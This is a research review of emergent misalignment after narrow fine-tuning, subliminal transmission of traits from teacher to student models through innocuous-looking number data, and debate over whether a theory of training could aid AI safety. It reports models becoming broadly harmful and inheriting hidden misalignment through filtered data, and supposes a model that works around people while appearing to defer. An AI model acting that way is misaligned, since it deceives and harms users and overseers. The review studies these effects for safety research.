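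The team compared three pairs of narrow and general solutions, all in the 24th of a model's 48 layers. Two pairs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank of the change and α sets its scale. One pair had rank 1 and another rank 32. The remaining pair used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next).

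To measure efficiency, the team rescaled each trained weight change to a range of norms and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each norm. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow solution did, and that loss was also lower.

To measure stability, they replaced each trained set of weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. This changes the direction of the weights and keeps their overall size about the same. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The models reverted to the general solution.

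A model with two weights can reproduce this pattern. Let s be the model's tendency to give a harmful answer, and let the loss on the training examples be ln(1 + e^(−s)). One weight, g, affects every subject and the other, m, affects only medicine. Suppose that the original model is built so that g has three times the effect of m:

- On a medical question, s = 3g + m.
- On any other question, s = 3g.

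The training data contain only medical questions. With a weight norm of 1, the general solution (g = 1, m = 0) has a loss of 0.049 and the narrow solution (g = 0, m = 1) has a loss of 0.313. Perpendicular noise with ε = 0.3 raises the average loss by 0.009 for the general solution and by 0.093 for the narrow one. Gradient descent from zero always moves g three times as far as m, so the harmful tendency it produces on medical questions appears at nine tenths of its strength on every other subject. A penalty on other subjects can hold g at zero, but if the penalty is removed, gradient descent starts increasing g again because the loss on the training data is still positive.

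This is the same kind of implicit bias that appeared in matrix completion, where the data also left part of the answer open. But the factor of 3 was an assumption, and in a real model it would stand for whatever earlier training had made easy to change. Soligo and colleagues found that, for a given weight norm, the general solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that pretraining is responsible. In a talk on the work, they acknowledged that they had run no pretraining experiments, that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding, and that they had not tested whether the measures predict anything new.

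Another possible explanation is that a conditional rule incurs a large loss when it fails. Suppose a narrow model gives the desired harmful word a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the medical examples, but on the other 10% fails to recognise the question as medical and gives the word a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is 0.79. A model that always gives the word a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, although its average probability is lower. However, language models are good at recognising medical questions, so it is unclear why they would fail so often.

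These quantities can't be used to tell that the general solution is the harmful one. The losses and the effects of noise would be identical if g in the two-weight model had made answers politer on every subject. The learning coefficient from the previous section can't be used to identify harm either, because it measures complexity. The team could compare the two solutions because people had already read the models' answers and learned which behaviour to look for.

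### What predicts the misalignment?

If the general solution is easier to reach, a different training schedule might still lead to another solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for one by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate in different ways. Training loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the alignment score on 320 questions about harmful topics, so runs that fitted the data better tended to be more misaligned. Whenever one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than another, the scores differed by at most about 1.5 points out of 100. These runs give no sign of a well-aligned solution that ordinary training could reach, though they cover only one model and one dataset.

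The same study found that the model's state before fine-tuning partly determines which questions it will answer badly. A linear model that used only the original model's activations on a question explained 20–50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. The harmfulness of the training data also only partly determined the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues trained on human-written answers to chemistry questions on Stack Overflow, the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

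Superficial features of the data can change an experiment's conclusions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice made it misaligned, as in earlier studies. Good advice then seemed to repair it after about 40 examples and make it resistant to a second round of bad advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the repaired model could become misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and the sudden change in the LoRA weights that an earlier study had reported.

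Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They recorded the original model's activations on 822 questions that people had put to chatbots, and measured each one's distance from the average activation on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the questions that had been closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions. Both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

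Li, Dai and colleagues changed only the format of the data, rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. This helps explain why bad advice causes more misalignment than insecure code, since most test questions look more like requests for advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea of a single direction for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had extracted misalignment directions from the activations of models fine-tuned on different data and found them very similar, with cosines above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5%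 to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of training data share a small set of directions that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing them from the weight gradients reduced it only to 26.6%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

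These findings are partly compatible, because a shared direction may carry the harmful behaviour while the distance from the training data determines how strongly it appears. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unresolved. In their view, the existing evidence is not enough to choose between the explanations, because each is based on a different combination of models, data and training settings.

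One study used a single procedure to fine-tune eight models on 13 datasets and test each for eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on more than 3,000 questions outside the field of the training data. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in harmful behaviour, which supports the view that the effect is real. But models with the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight kinds of behaviour, so two studies that report the same rate may be describing different changes.

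*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the KL penalty lowers general misalignment but also makes the model worse at learning the narrow task. A defence that mixes in specially selected safe examples did well on both with as little as 5% added data, even though simple mixing had failed for Soligo and colleagues.

### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a person who reads the training data can at least see that something is wrong with it. Cloud and co-authors described a case in 2025 where the data look harmless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

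1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers that it is the cat. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured the effect on a model with 7 billion weights. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction chose it in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from the teacher instructed to love cats chose it in 91.1%.

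This matters because developers often train models on the outputs of other models (distillation). Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, warn that a student could inherit misalignment from its teacher through a dataset with no misaligned text. Filtering the data for harmful content would not prevent this.

### Why one gradient step moves the student towards the teacher

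Cloud and co-authors proved a theorem about the effect, and Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short derivation in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. The teacher and the student start from the same weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let z(θ) be the vector of the network's outputs on the distillation data, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the weights at θ₀.

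1. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately JΔ.
2. The student minimises the squared loss ½‖z(θ) − z_teacher‖². At θ₀ the gradient is approximately −JᵀJΔ.
3. One gradient descent step with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by δ = ηJᵀJΔ.
4. The dot product of the two changes is Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The two steps point partly in the same direction whenever JΔ is not zero, meaning that the teacher's update changes its outputs on the distillation data to first order. The argument does not depend on what the data mean.

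To see what this does to the teacher's trait, suppose that the teacher acquired it by one small gradient descent step on some loss L_T, with learning rate η_T. Then Δ = −η_T∇L_T(θ₀), and the student's step changes L_T by approximately

∇L_T · δ = −(η/η_T)‖JΔ‖²

The student gets better, or at least no worse, at the teacher's original task without seeing any data from it.

Suppose a network has a single trainable weight a, a main output a and a side output 2a. The teacher starts at a = 1, and its main output is trained towards 2 with the squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1. One step moves a to 1.1 and the side output from 2 to 2.2. The student also starts at a = 1 but is trained only to match the teacher's side output. Its error there is −0.2, so the slope of the loss is −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, and one step moves a to 1.04. The student's main output is therefore also 1.04, closer to 2 than before.

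If the student has a different fixed weight, so that its side output is −2a, that output starts at −2 and has to reach 2.2. The error is −4.2 and the slope is 8.4, so one step moves a down to 0.16, away from the teacher. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds when the starting weights differ, because the difference between the two networks' outputs no longer reflects only what the teacher has learned, and the student's slopes no longer match the teacher's.

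### Tests on small networks

The simplest tests use images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The teacher and student networks each have one output per digit and a few extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher trains on the labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. Li, Ying and colleagues measured how well the student could then recognise digits.

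| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same starting weights, only the shared layers train | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, only the extra outputs' own weights train | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The student learns only if it starts from the teacher's weights, and only through the layers that the main and extra outputs share. Training on random noise worked better than training on real images of digits. Li, Ying and colleagues explain both findings with a kernel, related to the neural tangent kernel, that connects the two sets of outputs. They argue that noise affects more of the shared weights and so reveals more of what the teacher has learned.

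The theorem covers only one step, but real training takes many. After the first step, the student is no longer at θ₀, and its gradient could in principle point away from the teacher's trait. Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the distillation gradient and the gradient of the digit-recognition loss throughout training in 100 runs. The two gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of the steps. The students' average accuracy on digit recognition reached 55.3%.

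Removing the component along the digit-recognition gradient from every step on which the two gradients agreed cut accuracy to 10.1%, while the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. So the tiny agreement between the gradients accounted for nearly everything the student had learned about digits, and nobody could have told from the distillation loss whether the trait had passed to the student.

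Zhang and Chen found two limits. As the teacher's weights moved further from the shared start, the student first learned more and then less, as expected if the linear approximation breaks down. What the student learned also depended on which of the teacher's outputs it was trained to match. In another experiment, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in images of clothing, and the student was trained only to match the teacher's outputs on digits. A narrow fully connected network acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while convolutional networks acquired almost none. In the convolutional networks, the relevant part of the teacher's change had little effect on its digit outputs.

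### Tests on language models

The theorem fits the language model experiments less well, because in many of them the teacher gets its trait from an instruction and its weights do not change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) connects these experiments to the theorem. The instruction has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed steering vector to the teacher's activations, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a layer's constant terms, which is a change of weights. Removing the vector from the teacher while keeping the instruction eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student.

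They could also predict which traits would pass to the student. If adding an animal's vector to the original model did not change its preference for that animal, as with raccoons and frogs, the student did not acquire the preference. The student seemed to learn the vector in every case, but some vectors have no visible effect on behaviour.

This account also explains why traits rarely pass between different models, since the vector affects number sequences differently in each model. For example, a vector from OLMo did not help OLMo predict the numbers of a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the teacher works essentially as a random network that converts a bias into a pattern of numbers, and only a student with the same random structure can convert it back. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers in each answer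 destroys the signal.

However, Blank and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent did not pass on the traits, while Adam did. A small fraction of the LoRA weights have very large gradients, which dominate the update in plain gradient descent and obscure the weak, consistent signal from the teacher. Adam reduces their influence by using a separate step size for each weight. The theorem assumes a method close to plain stochastic gradient descent and does not cover Adam. These results do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees the direction of a small step but not its size. They do show that the theorem alone cannot predict when a language model will acquire a trait.

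Nief and colleagues found that transmission also depends on the form of fine-tuning. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A student at rank 32 chose wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% when tested without it, against a baseline of 8.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular settings. This makes accidental transmission less likely, but a test with a system prompt different from the one used in training could miss a trait that is present.

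Limiting how far the student's behaviour can change gives mixed results. On the digit network, Kitkana and Arora tried a KL penalty that started strong and faded during training. It only delayed the learning, and final accuracy still reached 49.0%, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tested a constant KL penalty on a language model that was acquiring malicious behaviour from its teacher. The strongest penalty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the intended task fell by 12.3 percentage points. A narrower penalty on the trait's direction cut the rate to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. Like the projection that stopped the digit network from learning, it requires knowing in advance which trait to look for.

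## The dispute over what a theory of training can offer AI safety

Researchers cannot tell from the equations of gradient descent which unwanted traits a model has acquired, and they disagree about whether a better theory of training would help. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues made a detailed case for such a theory and proposed calling it learning mechanics.

### Learning mechanics

The theory would predict coarse averages of training, such as the loss or the sharpness, rather than individual weights, just as the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Much of the work in earlier sections would count as learning mechanics, including the exact solutions for deep linear networks, the infinite-width limits, the edge of stability and the μP rules for transferring learning rates.

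Scaling laws are another example. The test loss of large networks falls as a power of the amount of data, network size and computation. If the loss were proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.1, ten times as much data would lower it by about 21%. Researchers find the exponent by fitting measurements. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponent in advance a decisive test of any explanation, and report that no existing framework can do so reliably in realistic settings. Even a correct prediction would cover only the average loss. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, developers can aim for a particular test loss without knowing what abilities the resulting model will have.

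Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to help with safety. Governments will probably need to regulate AI, which is difficult while nobody can describe the technology clearly, and a theory could identify the variables that matter. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal mechanisms that produce a trained network's behaviour. Their goals include rigorous foundations for safety work, but they do not derive a safety test or guarantee. They also say the theory should not try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be of little use.

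### Theorems that hold for any data

The convergence theorems for very wide networks guarantee the same training speed for true labels and random ones. Because they hold for any data, they would also give the same guarantee for a dataset of honest answers and a dataset of deceptive ones. LawrenceC, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that the 2016 paper on training with random labels did more than any other to end the optimism of theorists at the time.

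Some theories do take the data into account. In deep linear networks, the singular values of the target matrix set the order of learning, and the information exponent describes how hard a particular target is to learn. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, applied this approach to natural language. They studied word embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each word from how often words appear near each other. They started from an earlier result that these lists come from the strongest components of a matrix M with entries

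M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i measures how common word i is. The entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than they would by chance. A model with d numbers per word keeps the d strongest components of M, much as a factorised matrix learns its strongest components first.

They then assumed that, for some families of words, the entry depends only on the distance between the words' meanings. For the months, this distance is the time between them. As a smaller example, suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. This matrix has one component that is the same for all four seasons, and three others with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The two with eigenvalue 0.9 vary as a cosine and a sine over the year, so they place the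 seasons at equal intervals around a circle. The weaker one alternates between positive and negative from one season to the next.

The same calculation predicts a circle for the months, and Karkada and colleagues found one both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. At moderate embedding sizes, the circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, which carry the same information.

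This is a prediction about what a model learns, and it depends on the content of the data, but it covers only some of language. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to chords in Bach's music and to objects in the night sky, but says that many families of words will not have such a symmetry. It also says that the theorems concern word embeddings, and that applying them to a language model's activations relies on experimental evidence. Months have an obvious measure of distance, but it is not clear what the corresponding measure would be for honest and deceptive answers.

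### Rare inputs and the average loss

The training loss is an average over training inputs. If p(x) is the probability of input x and ℓ(x) the loss on it, then

loss = Σ p(x) ℓ(x)

An input with p(x) = 0 contributes nothing to the loss or the gradient, and a rare input contributes very little. Suppose a model responds harmfully to one request in a million, and responding correctly would lower the loss on those requests by 5. Fixing this would lower the average loss by 0.000005, which would be hard to notice among the ordinary fluctuations of training. If the model then received a billion requests from the same distribution, it would respond harmfully to about a thousand. Emergent misalignment is a harder case, because the harmful answers appear on subjects the fine-tuning data do not cover at all.

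Theorists can reply that implicit bias, as well as the loss, determines which solution training finds. Simon and colleagues add evidence that different networks often find similar solutions. For example, image generators with two different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different tasks can also develop similar internal representations, and the similarity tends to increase as the networks get larger and perform better. If this holds widely, training may determine much more of a model's behaviour than the loss alone does.

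Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how widely the internal similarity between models holds, and that the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it. Models with similar internals can also behave differently. In the experiments with bad medical advice, the narrow and general models differed only by a small change in one layer.

### No formula for honesty

Under gradient flow, any smooth function h of the weights changes at the rate

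dh/dt = −∇h · ∇L

The same dot product gave the rate of progressive sharpening and, in Kitkana and Arora's experiment, showed how a student network learned about digits. Researchers could therefore track a model's honesty during training if they could write honesty as a function of the weights.

There is no agreed way to do this for honesty or for a model's goals. Researchers can use a substitute, such as the score that a second language model gives to the answers, but the equation then predicts the score rather than the property itself. If the second model tends to score confident answers as honest, training that makes the answers more confident will appear to make them more honest.

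Simon and colleagues accept that functions with a human meaning are hard to describe mathematically. They give the example of a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using an image's pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to write. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

Their solution is to study networks at several levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning and interpretability its biology. A further level, comparable to psychology, would cover a model's abilities, personality and goals. Physics does not define health, but it does help biologists build instruments and understand cells. In the same way, learning mechanics could help interpretability researchers check their working assumptions, including these:

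- A feature, such as the presence of a particular topic, corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.
- A mechanism occupies an identifiable part of the network.
- Each feature or mechanism matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complicated computations consist of simpler, reusable parts.

A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold and when they fail. In the circle of months, for example, one concept takes up two dimensions instead of one. The theory could also explain why a mechanism forms, as evolution explains why an organ exists.

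So far this help is mostly planned. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem and say that even the meaning of "feature learning" is disputed. Until researchers have such definitions, a theorem about features cannot show that an interpretability tool has found all the features that matter for safety.

### What happens after training

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The output of a deployed language model also depends on the prompt and on a sampling rule, which chooses each word from the probabilities that the model produces. Suppose the model gives an acceptable word a probability of 0.99 and a harmful one 0.01. With the same weights and training loss, a rule that always takes the most probable word will never produce the harmful one, while a rule that samples according to the probabilities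 will produce it about once in a hundred times.

Long interactions make the difference larger because each output becomes part of the next input. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each of 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. Real steps are not independent, because one mistake can lead to another or the model can correct it. Either way, the model may face inputs unlike any in its training data.

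The work on transformers that solve regression problems partly answers this objection, since it covers inference as well as training. But the task was a single prediction from a list of numbers, with no sampling, and the output did not affect later inputs. Simon and colleagues rely on the other levels of study for the behaviour of a deployed model. One reader of a LessWrong review of their paper liked the comparison with physics, biology and psychology, but asked whether there will ever be a formal theory of psychology.

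### Few uses so far

In that review, *Quick Paper Review* (2026), LawrenceC praised the paper as an introduction to the field but thought it made a stronger case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. Most of the work so far explains facts that experimenters already knew. μP and similar scaling rules are the main exception, but people can also find these rules by experiment or by analysing very simple networks. LawrenceC added that, according to engineers, academic theories of this kind have not been useful for large language models.

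The review's more serious criticism for safety is that learning mechanics does not try to discover the algorithm inside any particular network, and so offers no prospect of auditing one. An auditor wants to know whether a particular model will behave badly. A law about averages over many networks or inputs cannot be used to determine that, just as the gas law cannot be used to locate a particular molecule. The criticism does not contradict Simon and colleagues, who assign the search for such algorithms to interpretability, but it limits what they can promise regulators.

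A few days later, LawrenceC wrote that this judgement had been a little too harsh. The research behind μP belonged to a longer tradition, which had made predictions that experiments confirmed. LawrenceC still doubted that a theory would explain which features a network learns.

Optimisation researchers have a similar dispute about whether their theory is useful in practice. In a 2026 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, Mark Schmidt described an enormous gap between theory and practice. Adam began as a course project, and Muon came out of informal contests to train a small language model quickly. Reviewers rejected the paper on AdamW, now a standard variant of Adam, three times, partly because it lacked a theoretical justification.

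Schmidt still thinks that simple theory can help people choose a learning rate and a batch size. The right choice depends largely on whether the true gradient or the noise from mini-batches dominates the steps. This theory concerns the speed and stability of training and does not predict what the trained model will do.

### Is a theory of data missing?

A commenter on LawrenceC's review drew a different lesson from the theory's failure to help with large language models. The theory of the learning process is now sophisticated, the commenter argued, so its failure suggests that the important complexity lies in the data. The commenter compared this with neuroscience, where knowing how individual neurons work helps show how much of the brain's complexity must come from their organisation.

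The reader also conceded that the existing theory of data is weak. Writing code in Ruby is obviously more like writing code in Python than like designing a jet turbine. But researchers who had only a loss function for each task would have no principled way to tell which two were similar.

LawrenceC was not convinced, arguing that the theory of 2016 was also sophisticated and also failed to help. The random-label experiment had already shown that any theory of generalisation must refer to what the network is learning. LawrenceC thought simple models of superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has units, had achieved more than all of deep learning theory. These models led to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active and which at least one leading AI company uses in production. LawrenceC asked why a theory of data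 should do better if theories of learning have been of little practical use.

Both sides appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner does better than another on average across all possible tasks. Suppose a task has four possible inputs, each with label 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of three. If all sixteen ways of labelling the inputs are equally likely, the missing label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any guess is right half the time. A learner can do better only if real tasks follow some pattern and it favours guesses that fit that pattern. The reader emphasised the pattern in the tasks, while LawrenceC emphasised the learner, remarking that a rock does not generalise however much data it receives.

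The example supports Simon and colleagues, who answer that the field needs a theory of the structure in data as well as a theory of how models learn it. They include both in learning mechanics, but the theory of data is still an open problem, and they ask which few statistics of a dataset determine what a model learns. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a post by a researcher in the field, also finds no satisfying theory of data yet and names the work on single-index models as the closest candidate.

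### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also put data at the centre, but they start from the needs of safety. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most current methods of alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want, work by shaping the training data.
2. Patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside the model.
3. These structures determine how the model behaves on new inputs.
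4. To control behaviour on new inputs, developers therefore need to understand how data shape structure and how structure shapes behaviour.

Many alignment methods do fit the opening claim. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on tasks paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it towards answers that people prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard both as ways of changing the effective training data. Reinforcement learning fits less neatly, because the model's own actions affect which data it receives next. The researchers consider this a further challenge for any theory, and expect it to matter more as developers train more agents.

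There is good evidence that training data shape the structure that forms inside a model, at least in small models. Small language models, for example, first learn which words follow each other in pairs, then learn longer sequences, and later develop mechanisms that continue repeated text and match nested brackets.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues turn to singular learning theory to explain such patterns in general. One of them, Jesse Hoogland, earlier argued in a series of posts, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and that a useful replacement would probably build on singular learning theory. Dmitry Vaintrob disagrees in part. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that the finite size and high dimension of real networks limit how far the theory applies to them. He considers the experiments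 in this area valuable but does not think they confirm the theory.

The claim that structure determines behaviour is trivially true, because the weights and the input determine the probabilities of a model's outputs. It becomes useful only if a description much shorter than the full list of weights is enough to predict the behaviour. Interpretability researchers have found many such descriptions for particular behaviours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical link between these structures and generalisation remains unclear.

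They also argue that good data may not be enough, even if only the intended behaviour minimises the loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a simpler rule might agree with them on most training examples. Bayesian inference can favour the simpler rule when data are limited, and the regression experiments suggest that gradient descent sometimes does too. Compressing a model to run on a phone could make this worse, because compression tends to give up accuracy for simplicity.

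Real data also contain patterns that developers may not want a model to act on. A model that has learned how often people make bad decisions might work around them while appearing to defer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that both problems could happen, but do not demonstrate either in a deployed model.

### Choosing what a network learns through its data

*Patterning*, in which George Wang and Daniel Murfet tried to control structure through data, provides a small test of the argument. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because the counting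 rule gets all of them wrong.

Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the learning coefficient λ of each solution, which measures its complexity. They then generated more examples of the kinds whose effects differed most between solutions. Sequences that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end made the nesting rule more complex. After they added such sequences, all 100 retrained networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

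Adding sequences with nearly equal numbers of brackets had the opposite effect and raised the average to 0.497. The new data changed which rule training tended to find without contradicting either one, because both rules classify every added example in the same way.

The method also worked on part of a language model with 3 million parameters. When Wang and Murfet gave zero weight to the words that continue a repeated sequence, the attention heads that normally handle repetition almost entirely failed to form.

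These results support the idea that people can use data to choose between solutions with the same loss. Two details weaken them as a test of the theory. Wang and Murfet intended the sequences with nearly equal counts to make the counting rule more complex, but the sequences made the nesting rule simpler instead. The reasoning also relies on the unproved link between Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent.

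The method has a more basic limit for safety. It started from networks that people had already sorted by their answers to the omitted sequences. Wang and Murfet knew both rules and had a test to tell them apart. A developer who did not suspect that a model had learned a harmful rule would have no such test.

### Is understanding necessary?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues doubt that trial and error will be enough for AI safety, even though developers have built today's models with almost no theory of how structure affects generalisation, and current alignment methods work surprisingly well. They compare AI to steam engines. Engineers built the early ones by tinkering, but accidents became more serious as pressures and temperatures rose, and safety then required a theory of heat. They expect advanced AI to push the world into conditions that its training data do not cover, where experience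 will be a poor guide. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not show that the theory must explain the inside of a model. Better tests, or limits on where people use the model, might also prevent many failures.

Others think the necessary understanding is out of reach, and that people should rely instead on safeguards around the model and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that sparse autoencoders have already found rich, interpretable structure in large language models, and that larger models may prove easier to interpret. This shows that some understanding is possible, though they concede that the degree needed for safety may not be.

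*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI systems also helps them build more capable ones, and that a science of AI would probably increase capabilities long before it solved alignment. But it also argues that, without a mature science, institutions will find it prohibitively difficult to tell real solutions from false ones.

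The uses of learning mechanics so far fit the concern about capabilities. μP reduces the computation needed to tune large models, and the practical goals that Simon and colleagues list are better performance for the same computation and data, faster training and less tuning. They do address the related worry that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They reply that safety will require some human oversight, and that a theory people can read would help the overseers. This is a reason to want the theory, but it does not settle whether the safety benefits would arrive before the gains in capability.
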